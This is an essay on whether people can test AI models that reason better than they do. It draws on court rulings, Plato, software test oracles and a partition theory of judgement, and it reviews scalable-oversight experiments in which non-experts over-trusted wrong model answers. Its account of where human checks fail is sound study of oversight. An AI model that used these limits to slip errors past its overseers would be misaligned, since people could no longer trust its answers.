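# Whether people can test machines that reason better than they do

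## The question, and what a test needs

A knowledge technology is a system that produces answers, proofs, forecasts or advice. The expert systems of the 1970s were early examples, and today's AI models are the most capable. People usually test such a system by comparing its output with what they already know. This method becomes less reliable once the system reasons better than the person testing it. Courts, philosophers and software engineers faced versions of this problem before modern AI models existed.

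Judges face this problem when they rule on scientific testimony. In *Daubert v. Merrell Dow Pharmaceuticals, Inc* (1995), a US federal appeals court considered the case of two children born with limb defects who had sued the maker of Bendectin, a morning-sickness drug. Their scientists were ready to testify that the drug was to blame, based on reanalyses of other people's studies of patients, animal experiments, and the drug's chemical resemblance to suspect compounds. The Supreme Court had told judges to decide whether such testimony amounted to "good science". The three judges hearing the case were, as Judge Kozinski wrote for them, "largely untrained in science and certainly no match for any of the witnesses".

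The judges asked questions they could answer without redoing the epidemiology. They asked whether these scientists had studied Bendectin before lawyers hired them, and whether they had published the work or asked colleagues to review it. None had done any of these things. But the judges rejected most of the testimony because of arithmetic. California law required the children to show that the drug had more likely than not caused their injuries. Suppose limb defects occur in 1 birth per 1,000 without a drug and in 2 per 1,000 with it. Half of the affected children whose mothers took the drug would have had the defect anyway, so the chance that the drug caused any one case is exactly half. To meet the legal standard, the drug must therefore more than double the risk, and none of the statistical experts claimed that it did. The judges could reach this ruling without settling what Bendectin does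 to an embryo, and they conceded that even peer review does not guarantee a correct conclusion.

Courts may now have to assess evidence produced by a machine. The US judiciary's Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) reported in May on AI output that reaches a court without any expert, for instance through a witness who merely "pressed the button" on a face-recognition program that no lawyer can cross-examine. The committee's draft Rule 707 would hold such output to the standards for expert testimony, and would ordinarily require an expert to explain how the system reliably produced it. Some commentators had argued that unbiased validation tests should be enough. The committee recommended no action for the time being. *Existing Rules, Emerging Changes* (2026), a bulletin from the law firm Baker Botts, reports that panellists at the committee's October meeting struggled to separate "AI-generated"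 conclusions from ordinary uses of software. By November, Overley's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* (2026) described officials as moving towards shelving the project. The draft rule would shift the difficulty of assessing the system from the judge to an expert, which helps only as long as some expert understands the system well enough to explain it.

The question is whether people can use tests to find out if a system that reasons better than they do gives correct answers. They might be able to do this for only some kinds of answers, or with a known error rate.

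### Plato's doctor

In Plato's *Charmides* (trans. W. R. M. Lamb, 1927), Critias defines temperance as a "science of science", meaning knowledge of what one knows and does not know, which would extend to what other people know. Someone with this knowledge would do only what he understood, leave everything else to people who understood it, and so live without error. Socrates asks whether this person could tell a real doctor from a man pretending to be one.

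Socrates argues that someone who had only a science of knowledge in general could not test a doctor. People know health through medicine and harmony through music. The general science covers neither subject, so someone who has it can tell that a man knows something, but not that he knows medicine. To test a doctor, an examiner has to look at cases of health and disease and judge whether the doctor speaks truly and acts rightly in them, which requires knowing medicine. Only a doctor, then, can examine a doctor, and a craftsman can pick out only his "fellow-artist". Socrates does suggest that the general skill may have a smaller benefit, which is to help someone examine other people more surely, though only about things he has learned himself.

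Plato's conclusion depends on the claim that an examiner must judge the doctor's words and acts by medicine's own standards. A patient might instead count recoveries, and a judge might ask who has reviewed the doctor's work. The philosopher Alvin Goldman has classified the indirect evidence a layman can use to choose between rival experts. Indirect tests still tend to depend on medical knowledge, because somebody has to tell a cure from a temporary improvement, and a reviewer has to be competent. Plato's argument looks sound for the direct examination of a specialist, but it does not settle the harder question of how much an indirect examination can establish.

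### Case, output, standard, verdict

Software engineers have worked out in detail what a test is, partly because they want machines to run their tests. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, a survey of the field by Barr, Harman and colleagues, describes testing as stimulating a system and observing its response. To produce a result, someone or something must then accept or reject that response. A test therefore needs a case for the system to handle, an output, a standard for judging whether the output is acceptable, and a verdict. In a school exam, these are the question, the pupil's answer, the marking scheme and the mark.

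Testers use the term "oracle", which goes back to a 1978 paper by William Howden, for any source they rely on for the correct output. A written specification or an earlier version of the program can serve as an oracle. Barr and colleagues note that when nothing else is adequate, the final source is a person with informal expectations of what the program should do.

They define the possible errors precisely. Let D be the oracle and let *a* be a test. D(*a*) is true when the oracle accepts what the system did. Let G be the ground truth, an ideal oracle that always gives the right verdict.

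- D is sound if D(*a*) implies G(*a*): whatever it accepts is in fact right.
- D is complete if G(*a*) implies D(*a*): it accepts everything that is right.

An unsound oracle sometimes accepts a wrong answer, which is a false acceptance, and an incomplete one sometimes rejects a right answer. An oracle can easily be sound by rejecting everything or complete by accepting everything, but in general no oracle is both. The survey allows for one philosophical exception, in which a person could count as a correct oracle if being correct just means being judged correct by people. That is reasonable for judging whether a web page looks tidy, but it doesn't help with a proof or a diagnosis, which can be wrong even when everyone who looks at it approves.

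*The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing*, an essay on the website of the testing teacher Cem Kaner, goes further and treats every oracle as a fallible aid. Suppose a program adds 2 and 2 and returns 4, but takes ten hours to do it. Something is plainly broken, yet an oracle that checks only the number will pass the program.

Testers once assumed that an expected result would be available. The computer scientist Elaine Weyuker challenged this in a 1982 paper, *On Testing Non-Testable Programs*. She called a program non-testable if no oracle exists to check its output, or if working out the right output is possible in theory but impractical. This is common because people often write a program precisely to learn something they do not know. According to Kaner's essay, practitioners only came to appreciate the problem at a conference in 1998.

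They had been testing such programs all along, and a small example shows how. Suppose a tester who cannot do long multiplication has to check a program that multiplies decimals. *The Oracle Problem and the Teaching of Software Testing* uses the example 1.465732 × 2.74312. The first number lies between 1 and 2 and the second between 2 and 3, so the product must lie between 2 and 6. If the program returns 7,000,000, the tester can reject it without knowing the product. Both numbers end in 2, so the exact product must also end in 4, at the eleventh decimal place. The tester can also swap the two numbers and check that the result stays the same, a kind of check that engineers call metamorphic testing.

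Each check is a partial oracle, meaning it can show that the program is wrong but not that it is right. A program that always returned 5.02067876384, regardless of the order of the numbers, would pass all three checks, even though the true product is 4.02067876384. The tester still learns something from a pass, because many faulty programs would fail.

Most research has been on easier situations than this tester's. Barr and colleagues collected 694 publications on test oracles from 1978 to 2012. Of these, 317 dealt with judging a program against a formal specification, and 56 with having no automatic oracle.

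### Three abilities a tester may lack

AI models have made it common to test a system without an answer key. Companies used to test a fraud-detection model against transactions that professional fraud analysts had labeled in advance. In *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us*, Huyen observes that this stops working when experts are unavailable or the model outperforms them. Huyen compares the tester to a student evaluating the teacher's solution. Most people can spot a mistake in a first-grader's sum, but few can spot one in doctoral-level mathematics.

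A tester who is worse than the system at a task may be unable to find the answer, follow the reasoning that leads to it, or recognise a right answer on sight. She can lack one of these abilities and still have another. Someone who has spent ten minutes failing to unscramble a word recognises the solution as soon as a friend says it. A student can follow every line of a proof she could never have found, even if the theorem alone would not have struck her as true. A competent reader could write a good summary of a book, but she can tell little about the accuracy of a fluent summary if she has not read the book. As Huyen points out, she might need to read it first.

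A tester who can recognise the right answer hardly needs the other two abilities. A tester who can only follow the reasoning needs to see all of it and have time to work through it before reaching a verdict. The Bendectin judges had none of the three abilities when it came to the drug itself, so they turned to publication records and a legal threshold.

### Epistemic opacity

Philosophers of science call a process that someone cannot follow epistemically opaque. In *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, Humphreys (2009) defines a process as opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not then know all of its epistemically relevant elements, meaning the parts that bear on whether the result is justified. Which elements are relevant depends on the person, since one mathematician may need to see a step that another finds too trivial to write down. Study may remove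 this kind of opacity. Humphreys calls a process *essentially* opaque to a person if the person's nature makes it impossible to ever know all of the relevant elements.

According to Humphreys, most computer simulations belong in the stronger class for human beings, because the computations are too fast and complex for any person or group to reproduce or understand in practice. Large scientific collaborations already divide work so that no member understands the whole, but in those cases someone understands each part. With simulations, people have to evaluate methods that go beyond their own abilities, a problem Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament.

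Schliesser (2026), in *In the Next Great Transformation AI will not eliminate genuine expertise*, restates the idea for people who have decisions to make. A process is opaque to them when they cannot survey its steps in time, so they have to decide how much opacity to tolerate by weighing the value of the output against the effort of inspecting the steps. Physicists long ago accepted opacity in some Monte Carlo simulations, which estimate a quantity by repeated random sampling. Human minds are often opaque to each other too, yet people still learn which colleagues to rely on. People can therefore test an opaque process in other ways, even though they cannot inspect its steps.

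Philosophers disagree about whether Humphreys drew the boundary in the right place. Beisbart (2021), in *Opacity thought through*, finds the definition too narrow. Alvarado (2021), in *Explaining Epistemic Opacity*, argues that some opacity in simulations and machine learning is not due to any limitation of the person examining them. If that is right, better training for testers would not remove all of the opacity.

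Schliesser's practical worry is about research mathematics. The mathematician Terence Tao has complained that AI tools usually give no good indication of how confident they are in an answer, and Schliesser adds that an answer without steps people can follow is fragile until somebody very skilled has checked it. As AI solves the easier problems, fewer people understand the related mathematics, and each check takes more effort. Machines could do the checking, but they would be opaque too. This last step seems too quick, because a proof checker, a program that verifies every step of a proof written in a formal language, may work far too fast for anyone to watch and still apply rules simple enough for people to inspect.

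### What "exceeds" means

A system can exceed its tester by taking more steps than a person can survey, working faster, knowing more, or using concepts the tester doesn't have. A pocket calculator, for example, is faster than any person but doesn't use concepts that people lack. Testers need different help in each case. More time or more people will sometimes allow them to check a large number of steps, though Humphreys doubts that any group could catch up with a typical simulation. A tester who lacks knowledge can study or ask someone who has it.

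The most awkward case is when people lack the concepts they need. Humphreys borrows an illustration from the physicist Steven Weinberg. If a computer recorded the movement of every molecule in a glass of water, nothing in the huge record would identify turbulence or temperature for a reader who did not already have those concepts. Some simulations also generate large-scale patterns for which scientists must invent new descriptions. Humphreys leaves open how far people could come to understand conceptual categories that are not human at all.

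### The kinds of remedy

The remedies differ mainly in what they leave for a human to judge. Experts can write an exam and its answer key in advance, so that marking takes no expertise. The system can supply a certificate with its answer, which is extra information that makes the answer easy to check, or a formal proof that a proof checker can verify. A tester can ask the system several related questions and check whether the answers are consistent, without knowing the right ones. Other AI models can criticise an answer, or argue for opposing answers, before a weaker judge. Researchers study this arrangement under the name scalable oversight. A tester can also check the reasoning trace, the text a model writes while working towards its answer, for mistakes. Or the tester can ignore the reasoning and look at results, such as whether the code runs, the forecast comes true or the patient recovers.

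## The argument that a verdict cannot be finer than the tester's own judgement

Socrates argued that only a doctor can examine a doctor. His reasoning extends to any tester and any system, in five steps:

1. A tester's verdict on an output depends only on what she perceives of it.
2. She therefore gives the same verdict to any two outputs that she cannot tell apart.
3. A system more capable than she is draws distinctions that she does not draw.
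4. When a right output and a wrong one differ only by such a distinction, she passes both or fails both.
5. The result of her test therefore depends partly on her, and not only on the system.

Steps 1 and 3 are assumptions. Step 2 follows from step 1, and step 4 follows from step 2. Step 5 holds only if cases like those in step 4 come up, which depends on the task and on how the tester judges it.

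### Four proofs

Suppose a tester knows school algebra but has never studied infinite sums. She has to mark four short proofs as valid or flawed.

- Proof 1 concludes that two odd numbers add up to an even number, because (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1). It is valid.
- Proof 2 concludes that two odd numbers multiply to give an even number. It expands (2a + 1)(2b + 1) as 4ab + 2a + 2b, which leaves out a final 1, so it is flawed.
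- Proof 3 concerns an infinite grid of positive numbers. It adds up each row, adds the row totals together, and concludes that going column by column would give the same grand total. It is valid, because the order of addition never matters when every number is positive.
- Proof 4 takes the same step with a different grid, which has 1s along the diagonal, a −1 immediately to the right of each 1, and zeros everywhere else. Every row adds up to 0, so the proof concludes that the columns also have a grand total of 0. It is flawed, because the order can matter when an infinite grid contains negative numbers.

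The tester spots the missing 1 in Proof 2. Proofs 3 and 4 look equally good to her, since both move from rows to columns and she doesn't know that the minus signs matter. If she gives them the same mark, she either accepts a flawed proof or rejects a valid one. Of the 16 ways to mark four proofs as valid or flawed, 8 give Proofs 3 and 4 the same mark. None of those 8 is fully correct, so she can get at most three of the four proofs right. If she guesses instead, accepting each of the two independently with probability p, her chance of getting both right is p(1 − p), which is at most a quarter.

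Suppose that one AI model writes ten proofs like Proof 3 and another writes ten like Proof 4. If the tester accepts both kinds of proof, she gives both models full marks. A mathematician gives the second model zero. The tester and the mathematician marked the same ten proofs, so the difference in that model's score comes from their judgement.

Something similar happens when AI models do the marking. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) cites Yang and colleagues, who found that a model's benchmark score can change when researchers replace the AI judge but keep the answers fixed. It also cites Goel and colleagues, who found that AI judges give higher scores to models whose mistakes resemble their own.

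### Partitions

Mahran's paper develops the argument as a small mathematical theory. P(x) is what the tester perceives when she sees an item x. Two items x and y are equivalent for her if P(x) = P(y). Grouping equivalent items together divides the collection into non-overlapping groups, called cells, and this division is called a partition. The tester's partition of the four proofs is {1}, {2}, {3, 4}.

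The theory has one axiom, which is that anything a person or system does in response to an item depends on the item only through P. A verdict f then has the form f(x) = g(P(x)), where g is whatever rule the tester applies to what she perceives. If P(x) = P(y), it follows that

f(x) = g(P(x)) = g(P(y)) = f(y).

This calculation proves the lemma that Mahran sums up as "judgement is bounded by perception", and it establishes step 2 of the argument. A more sophisticated rule g would not help, because the difference between x and y is lost before g applies.

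One partition *refines* another if each of its cells lies inside a single cell of the other. A mathematician who can tell all four proofs apart has the partition {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, which refines the tester's, so the mathematician is at least as sharp as she is. Often neither of two partitions refines the other. A colleague who understands infinite sums but is careless with algebra, and never notices the missing 1, has the partition {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. He separates a pair that the tester confuses, but he confuses proofs 1 and 2, which she separates.

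Mahran expects this to be the usual situation between agents built differently, which weakens step 3. A system can be far more capable than its tester overall and still confuse two things she can easily tell apart, and she can catch those mistakes.

The word "perceives" raises a more serious difficulty. The tester can see that Proof 4 contains minus signs, and she could copy out both proofs without a mistake. Mahran counts copying as a way of telling items apart, so anything that can repeat its input word for word has the finest possible partition, whatever it understands. By that standard, anyone who can copy accurately can tell every pair of proofs apart, and the lemma places no limit on the tester's verdicts.

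The lemma is informative only if P describes what the tester takes into account when judging, not everything that reaches her eyes. The theory allows this because it lets researchers choose where to draw an agent's boundary. The limit then applies to a person using a particular method of judging, and she may be able to avoid it by changing her method.

### A floor but no ceiling

Besides the judging of proofs, the theory covers what the tester can learn about how finely a system discriminates. In Mahran's worked example, the items are twenty solutions to a problem, each with a final answer from 0 to 9 and reasoning that is either valid or flawed. The judge's marking rubric covers only the final answer, so the judge's partition has ten cells, each containing one valid and one flawed solution with the same answer.

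The judge then runs what Mahran calls an echo test, sending the system a solution and accepting any reply that looks the same, which here means it has the same final answer. A system that reads both the reasoning and the answer can pass on all twenty solutions, and so can one that reads only the answer. A system that misreads every 8 as a 3 cannot pass, because it gives the same reply to a solution ending in 8 and a matching one ending in 3, and the judge rejects that reply in at least one case.

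A full pass therefore shows that the system can distinguish at least everything the judge can. It sets no upper limit on what the system can distinguish, because a system that notices flawed reasoning gets the same result as one that ignores it. Mahran proves that no other test the judge can grade would guarantee finer discrimination, provided every item has at least one acceptable reply. Here, a judge can grade a test if items that look the same to that judge have the same acceptable replies. Harder questions demand more of the system but don't improve the judge's ability to tell items apart, so they don't raise the limit on what a pass can establish.

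The guarantee requires the judge to try both members of every pair that the system might confuse, which is impossible for any large collection of items. Mahran does not work out how many attempts would be enough. A system that chooses its replies at random may also pass by luck. Its chance of passing on both members of a pair it cannot tell apart is at most a quarter, and at most 4⁻ᵐ if the judge tries each of them *m* times. The theory also treats two items as either identical or different to an observer, whereas real perception comes in degrees.

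A failure is harder to interpret than a pass. Suppose the algebra tester sets the four proofs as an exam for an AI model and records "valid" as the right answer for both Proof 3 and Proof 4. A model that correctly calls Proof 4 flawed loses a mark because the tester missed the flaw. Answer keys written by experts can also contain mistakes that penalise correct answers.

The floor also concerns only discrimination, which is necessary for competence but not sufficient. If a system cannot tell two questions apart, and no single answer is right for both, it must get at least one of them wrong. But a photocopier, which returns every page as it received it, would pass an echo test on proofs without being able to mark any of them.

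A language model can usually repeat its prompt, so by Mahran's definition it already separates all its inputs, and Mahran accepts that its wrong answers are failures of competence. A tester who learns that such a model has reached the floor therefore learns very little about whether it can do mathematics. The lemma about the tester is the more useful part of the theory.

### Why people cannot see their own blind spots

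The lemma also covers a tester's reports about herself. If Proofs 3 and 4 look the same to her, she would give the same report after seeing either one. She cannot detect the gap by introspection, because seeing the two proofs feels no different from seeing the same kind of proof twice.

The result applies only to items she sees separately. Two proofs side by side count as a new item, and the lemma does not rule out her noticing a difference between them. If she saw both grids together, she might well wonder whether the minus signs matter. Otherwise, she has to learn about the blind spot from someone who draws the distinction she is missing.

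Psychologists have found this pattern. *The Dunning–Kruger Effect* (Dunning, 2011) describes an experiment by Dunning and Deanna Caputo in which psychology graduate students criticised the methods of four studies and then rated how well they had done. The researchers varied the number of flaws they planted in each student's studies. The flaws that students missed had no effect on their ratings. Once the researchers pointed those flaws out, the students rated their methodological skills significantly lower, except for the skills they used in their own research.

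Dunning also reports a study by Watts, Rush and Wright, in which first-year nursing students dressed a wound and then watched a video of themselves with an instructor. From the same video, the students noticed an average of about three mistakes that could have contaminated the wound, while the instructors noticed more than six. The students caught 92% of the errors the instructors saw in using gloves, but only 15% of those in handling swabs.

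A person who reveals a blind spot in the tester's judgement does not prove that he is right. If a colleague accepts Proof 3 and rejects Proof 4, the tester learns that he distinguishes between them but, as Mahran points out, not that his answers are correct. She has to trust him or study the subject until she can see the difference herself.

### Are poor performers bad judges?

The argument is about a tester's ability to judge reasoning, which may differ from her ability to reason. Kruger and Dunning (1999), in *Unskilled and Unaware of It*, argued that the two abilities often go together, because people need the same skills to do well at grammar or logic as they do to recognise good work. They tested Cornell University students on humour, grammar and logic. Students in the bottom quarter scored at the 12th percentile on average, but placed themselves at the 62nd.

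In another experiment, several weeks after a grammar test, Kruger and Dunning invited back the 17 students from the bottom quarter and the 19 from the top quarter, and asked each to mark five papers by other students. The correlation between the marks they gave and the papers' true scores averaged 0.66 for the strong students and 0.37 for the weak ones. The weak students did not lower their opinion of their own papers after seeing better ones.

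In a further experiment, 140 students attempted ten logic puzzles. A typical puzzle showed four cards marked A, 7, B and 4, with the rule that a card with a vowel on one side must have an odd number on the other. The students had to choose which cards to turn over to test the rule. The answer is the A and the 4, since only those could break it. Students in the bottom quarter solved 0.3 puzzles on average and believed they had solved 5.5. Half of all the students then received about ten minutes of training in this kind of logic. When the bottom-quarter students went back over their papers, those with training correctly judged 9.3 of their ten answers as right or wrong, compared with 3.5 for those without it. Nearly all of these answers were wrong, so the training mainly helped the students recognise their own errors.

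Critics have focused on the comparison between scores and self-ratings. McIntosh, Claydon and colleagues (2026), in *The Dunning–Kruger effect does not account for Covid-scepticism or vaccine hesitancy*, ask readers to imagine that nobody has any insight into their own ability and everyone rates themselves 3 or 4 out of 5. The worst performers would then overestimate themselves greatly and the best would underestimate themselves slightly, though all had equally poor insight. Subtracting each person's score from a rating that barely varies is enough to produce this pattern.

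They give a real example from Claessens and colleagues, who studied 2,043 hospital visitors who took a quiz about Covid-19. The bottom quarter averaged about 35% and the top quarter about 55%, but people at every level rated their own knowledge at around 7 out of 10.

The limits of a marking scale can have a similar effect. A student who usually scores 95 out of 100 can predict a mark at most 5 points higher than usual, but up to 95 points lower. Magnus and Peresetsky (2022), in *A Statistical Explanation of the Dunning–Kruger Effect*, had 665 students in Moscow predict their marks halfway through a statistics exam. A model containing only random error and the limits of the scale fitted the predictions almost perfectly.

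Dunning rejects the criticism. In Nautilus' *Why We Think We Know More Than We Do* (2026), he says that standard corrections for such statistical effects weaken the original finding only slightly.

The most careful test of this question is in *Skill and self-knowledge*, by McIntosh, Moore and colleagues (2022). They gave 151 current and former university students 90 pattern puzzles, each with two possible answers, and asked them to rate their confidence after every one. A separate set of 48 puzzles measured skill, so that luck on one set could not distort both sides of the comparison. The poor performers were less confident than the good ones, contrary to the popular picture of the overconfident fool. But they were also worse at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. They had poorer information to judge from, but McIntosh and colleagues found no sign that they made worse use of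 it.

Dunning told Nautilus that results of this kind support the original theory, because expertise helps people both perform and judge. This section doesn't need to settle the dispute about overconfidence, since both sides accept that less skilled people are worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. A modest tester is more likely to ask for help, but her modesty doesn't show her which proof is flawed. The criticism also doesn't affect the marking experiment, because that experiment compared marks for other people's papers with the papers' true scores. However, it involved only 36 students, and the weak markers' correlation of 0.37 was well above zero. They could partly tell better papers from worse ones, which fits badly with a theory in which people either see a distinction or miss it completely.

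Kruger and Dunning themselves listed cases in which people can judge what they cannot do. Basketball coaches understand techniques they cannot perform, and art appraisers evaluate calligraphy they could not produce. So the fact that a system performs better than its tester does not show that she is unable to judge it. She is unable to judge it only if she cannot make a distinction on which the verdict depends.

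### Three ways round the limit

A tester can sometimes ignore the reasoning and check a property of the result. Proof 4 concludes that the columns of its grid have a grand total of 0, which the algebra tester can check by adding them up. The first column contains a single 1, and every other column contains one 1 and one −1. The grand total is therefore 1, and the proof's conclusion is false. She can reject the proof even though she still doesn't know why the step from rows to columns failed. Step 4 of the argument assumed that the right output and the wrong one differed only in a way she could not detect, but here she can detect the difference by simple addition.

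The same check addresses Mahran's worry about who tests the tester. Mahran argues that confirming a tester is capable enough would take someone more capable, whose own ability would then need confirming, and so on, so nobody's adequacy as an evaluator is ever finally established. That may be true in principle, but the regress does little harm when a disagreement can be reduced to something everyone involved can see, just as the mathematician and the algebra tester can both add 1 and −1.

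A tester can also use an instrument. Two patients may feel equally warm to the touch even though a thermometer shows that one has a fever. In Mahran's terms, a nurse with a thermometer is a different agent from a nurse without one, and has a finer partition. Likewise, a tester with a proof checker only has to read whether it accepted the proof, though she depends on the checker and on whoever translated the theorem into its language.

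Another way is to combine testers who notice different things. The algebra tester has the partition {1}, {2}, {3, 4} and her careless colleague has {1, 2}, {3}, {4}. Mahran defines the *join* of several partitions as the one that separates two items whenever at least one of the originals does. Here the join is {1}, {2}, {3}, {4}, so together they can distinguish all four proofs, although neither can alone. Another tester makes the join finer only by separating a pair that all the others confuse.

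The join describes what the group could work out together, but they still need a good way to combine their verdicts. Suppose each tester accepts any proof in which they see no fault. The first then rejects only Proof 2, and the second rejects only Proof 4. If the pair reject every proof that either of them rejects, they mark all four correctly. Now add a third tester who judges exactly as the first does, and let the majority decide. Two of the three accept Proof 4, so the group accepts it, even though the second tester knew it was flawed. Mahran's theory does not cover voting. Dunning warns in *On Identifying Human Capital* (2015) that relying on the wisdom of crowds can mislead an organisation when too few of its people recognise the best idea. Rejecting a proof whenever anyone objects avoids that problem, but then a single mistaken objection is enough to reject a sound proof.

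The argument shows only that unaided judgement has a limit. A tester who relies on one way of judging cannot tell apart outputs that look the same under it, however many questions she asks. The limit does not apply to all testing, because she can change what she checks, or the tools or people she checks it with. She will accept Proof 4 if she only reads it and tries to follow the step from rows to columns, but she will reject it if she adds up the columns.

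## How well people judge answers they could not have produced

The tester who knew only school algebra accepted a flawed proof because she could not see what was wrong. Researchers can measure how often real people do the same with answers from AI models. They need someone who knows which answers are wrong so that they can count how many of those the testers accept.

### Sandwiching

In 2021 the researcher Ajeya Cotra proposed a way to meet this need. Researchers choose a task at which an AI model does better than ordinary people but worse than experts, so that its ability is sandwiched between theirs. Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022), in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*, set out how such an experiment would run:

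1. Non-experts receive the task and the model. They understand what they have to do, but they know too little to do it reliably or to tell when the model is wrong.
2. They use some method of oversight, such as questioning the model, to get answers from it that they can trust. They may not ask the experts or read anything the experts have written.
3. They stop when they are satisfied with the model's work.
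4. The experts, who have stayed out of the experiment until now, score that work. They compare it with what the model achieves when experts supervise it themselves.

A smaller gap in the last step indicates a better method of oversight. In Cotra's example, people without clinical training, who could not consult clinicians or the medical literature, would try to make a language model give only sound medical advice. Clinicians would then judge the result. If a method kept passing such tests on many tasks, researchers would have some reason to rely on it where no expert can check the outcome.

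Bowman and colleagues tried a simpler version. Participants could chat with the model but not retrain it, and the researchers used four-option multiple-choice questions with known answers in place of the experts. One set of questions came from MMLU, a collection of exam questions that range from school to professional level. The other came from QuALITY, which tests understanding of short stories of about 5,000 words. Participants had five minutes for each QuALITY question, too little time to read the story.

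| | MMLU | QuALITY |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 57% | 49% |
| Model alone, at its best | 66% | 67% |
| People with the model | 75% | 77% |
| Experts (published estimates) | 90% | 94% |

People using the model did better than the model alone and better than they did without it, which seemed encouraging for human oversight. But the experiment was small, with five people on each of two tasks, and the researchers excluded the best performer from each. Those two people had scored 84% and 89% without help, so they were hardly non-experts, but excluding them also removed the people the model was least likely to help. Participants also saw the right answer after each question, which nobody overseeing a superior system could expect.

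The participants were also often overconfident. The researchers combined their answers to each question, weighting each answer by the person's confidence. When the combined answer to an MMLU question had the maximum confidence of 99%, it was right 81% of the time.

Researchers still use the design. *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) applies it to people who want software from a language model but lack the expertise to check what they get.

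### Answering what you know and deferring on the rest

Bowman and colleagues thought good questioning had contributed to the gain. Participants said they cross-examined the model, asked it for specific facts, and asked it separately whether each possible answer was true or false.

In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) went back to the transcripts and found that people had sent the model an average of 4.5 messages on MMLU questions they answered correctly, compared with 5.6 on questions they got wrong. They did best on the questions for which they sent no messages. The same pattern appeared when Bowman's team repeated the experiment with a stronger model.

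Recchia and colleagues suggest that people gained on MMLU partly by answering the question themselves if they knew the answer and otherwise going along with the model. The transcripts don't prove this, because people probably talk longer about harder questions, which they would get wrong more often anyway. But simple arithmetic shows that this strategy could produce a gain of about the size observed.

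Suppose a person knows the answers to 40 out of 100 four-choice questions and guesses the other 60. On her own she gets about 40 + 15 = 55 right. A model gets 65% right, both on the questions she knows and on those she doesn't. If she answers her 40 questions and copies the model on the other 60, she gets 40 + 39 = 79 right, 14 more than the model, without assessing any of its arguments. She corrects 14 of the model's 35 errors, all on questions she could already answer, and accepts the other 21.

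Suppose the model improves until it gets all of her 40 questions right and 54 of the other 60. The model alone scores 94, and so does she with its help, because she corrects none of its six errors. She would have accepted any answer the model gave to those 60 questions, so her approval is no evidence that an answer was right. The strategy works only while she knows things the model does not, and that advantage shrinks as models learn more.

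The strategy cannot explain the gain on QuALITY, since people who had not read the story had few answers of their own to rely on. Recchia and colleagues found no link there between conversation length and success, which fits this. The participants' notes suggest another explanation. Participants asked the model for a quotation containing the answer, then searched the story for it. This checks the answer with far less skill and time than reading the story would take.

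*Ascertaining Learning* (2026), a paper on university mathematics, argues that overseeing AI takes little competence only where the answer is easy to check. For research-level arguments and unfamiliar problems, where people are most tempted to use AI, checking the answer takes nearly as much competence as producing it.

### Checking a model that is usually right

Recchia and colleagues then ran two experiments of their own, on questions that few participants would know anything about. Each question had two possible answers and was about law, surgery or Lojban, a constructed language with few speakers.

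In the first experiment, 192 people answered four questions each. The questions were chosen so that GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, had already answered exactly three of the four correctly. People gave an answer, questioned the model, and then answered again. Half of them first read two arguments written by the model, one for each possible answer, which amounts to a one-turn debate.

People got 55% right on their own. After talking to the model they got 69% right, or 73% if they had also read both arguments. Copying the model's original answers would have got 75% right, significantly more than the 69% for people who had not read the arguments.

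Their questioning sometimes helped. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025), in a longer version of *Confirmation bias*, report that people reached the right answer in 72 cases where the model's original answer had been wrong. In 40 of these, they caught the model contradicting itself or pieced the answer together from several replies. In another 20, the model argued for the right answer this time. People who had read both arguments also did better than the others on the questions the model had got wrong, though the overall difference between the two groups was not significant. But if the model had been wrong and consistent, there would have been no contradictions to find.

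The second experiment was the main one, and gave people much better conditions. The researchers hired 106 freelancers, who each worked through 48 questions over several weeks. For each question, a participant went through these steps:

1. She gave the probability that each answer was right.
2. She read the answer that GPT-4, in a version from June 2023, had chosen, along with its reasoning. The researchers told her only that such answers were "correct most of the time, but not all of the time".
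3. She gave her probabilities again.
4. She spent about 20 minutes researching the question online, without using any AI.
5. She gave her final probabilities.

Half of the participants also received a list of up to six research questions, which GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. In one problem, the task was to pick the better Lojban translation of "At the funeral, I could do nothing but cry." The two options differed in a single word, *klaku* or *krixa*. GPT-4 had chosen *klaku*, saying that *krixa* means "scream", and in its list it advised the participant to look up both words.

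In this arrangement, which researchers call open consultancy, the judge sees the model's own answer and its argument for that answer, then decides. In many earlier consultancy experiments, researchers told the model which answer to argue for, and half of the time it was the wrong one. A judge who always believes that kind of consultant scores 50%, so almost any sensible method looks good in comparison. With open consultancy, a judge can match the model's own score by always believing it, which in this experiment would have meant 75% (36 of 48 questions).

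The participants who received the research questions got 73% right, and those who did not got 74%, a difference that was not statistically significant. After twenty minutes of research on each of 48 questions, both groups scored about the same as they would have if they had believed everything the model told them. A second batch of participants earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer, and the two groups still scored only 75% and 74%.

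The longer version also describes ten people who answered the same questions using web search alone, without seeing the model's answers. They averaged 73%, about the same as everyone else, but their scores varied much more. Two scored 90% and 88%, higher than any of the 106 participants who had seen the model's answers, and another two scored 50% and 58%. Ten people are too few to support a firm conclusion, and the researchers did not assign them to this group at random. But the result fits the idea that seeing the model's answer moves people's scores towards the model's score, which helps people who are weak at research and holds back those who are strong at it.

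### Why research made people more confident in wrong answers

On the 12 questions that GPT-4 got wrong, people became more confident in its answer after reading it, and on average more confident still after doing their research. This is the most important finding, because these were the questions where they most needed the research to help. The research did have some value, since it raised confidence less for wrong answers than for right ones.

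Two well-known biases could have affected the participants' judgements. Automation bias is the tendency to assume that a machine's solution is correct and to pay too little attention to evidence against it. Confirmation bias is the more general tendency to look for and favour information that supports what one already believes. The two are hard to separate here because the participants already believed that the machine was probably right.

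Recchia and colleagues asked participants to summarise their reasoning, and many had taken a lack of contrary evidence as support for the AI's answer. One wrote that no information "specifically disputed the answer provided by AI" and concluded that the AI must be correct. Another said they did not understand the legal question and leaned towards the AI's answer because the AI was usually right.

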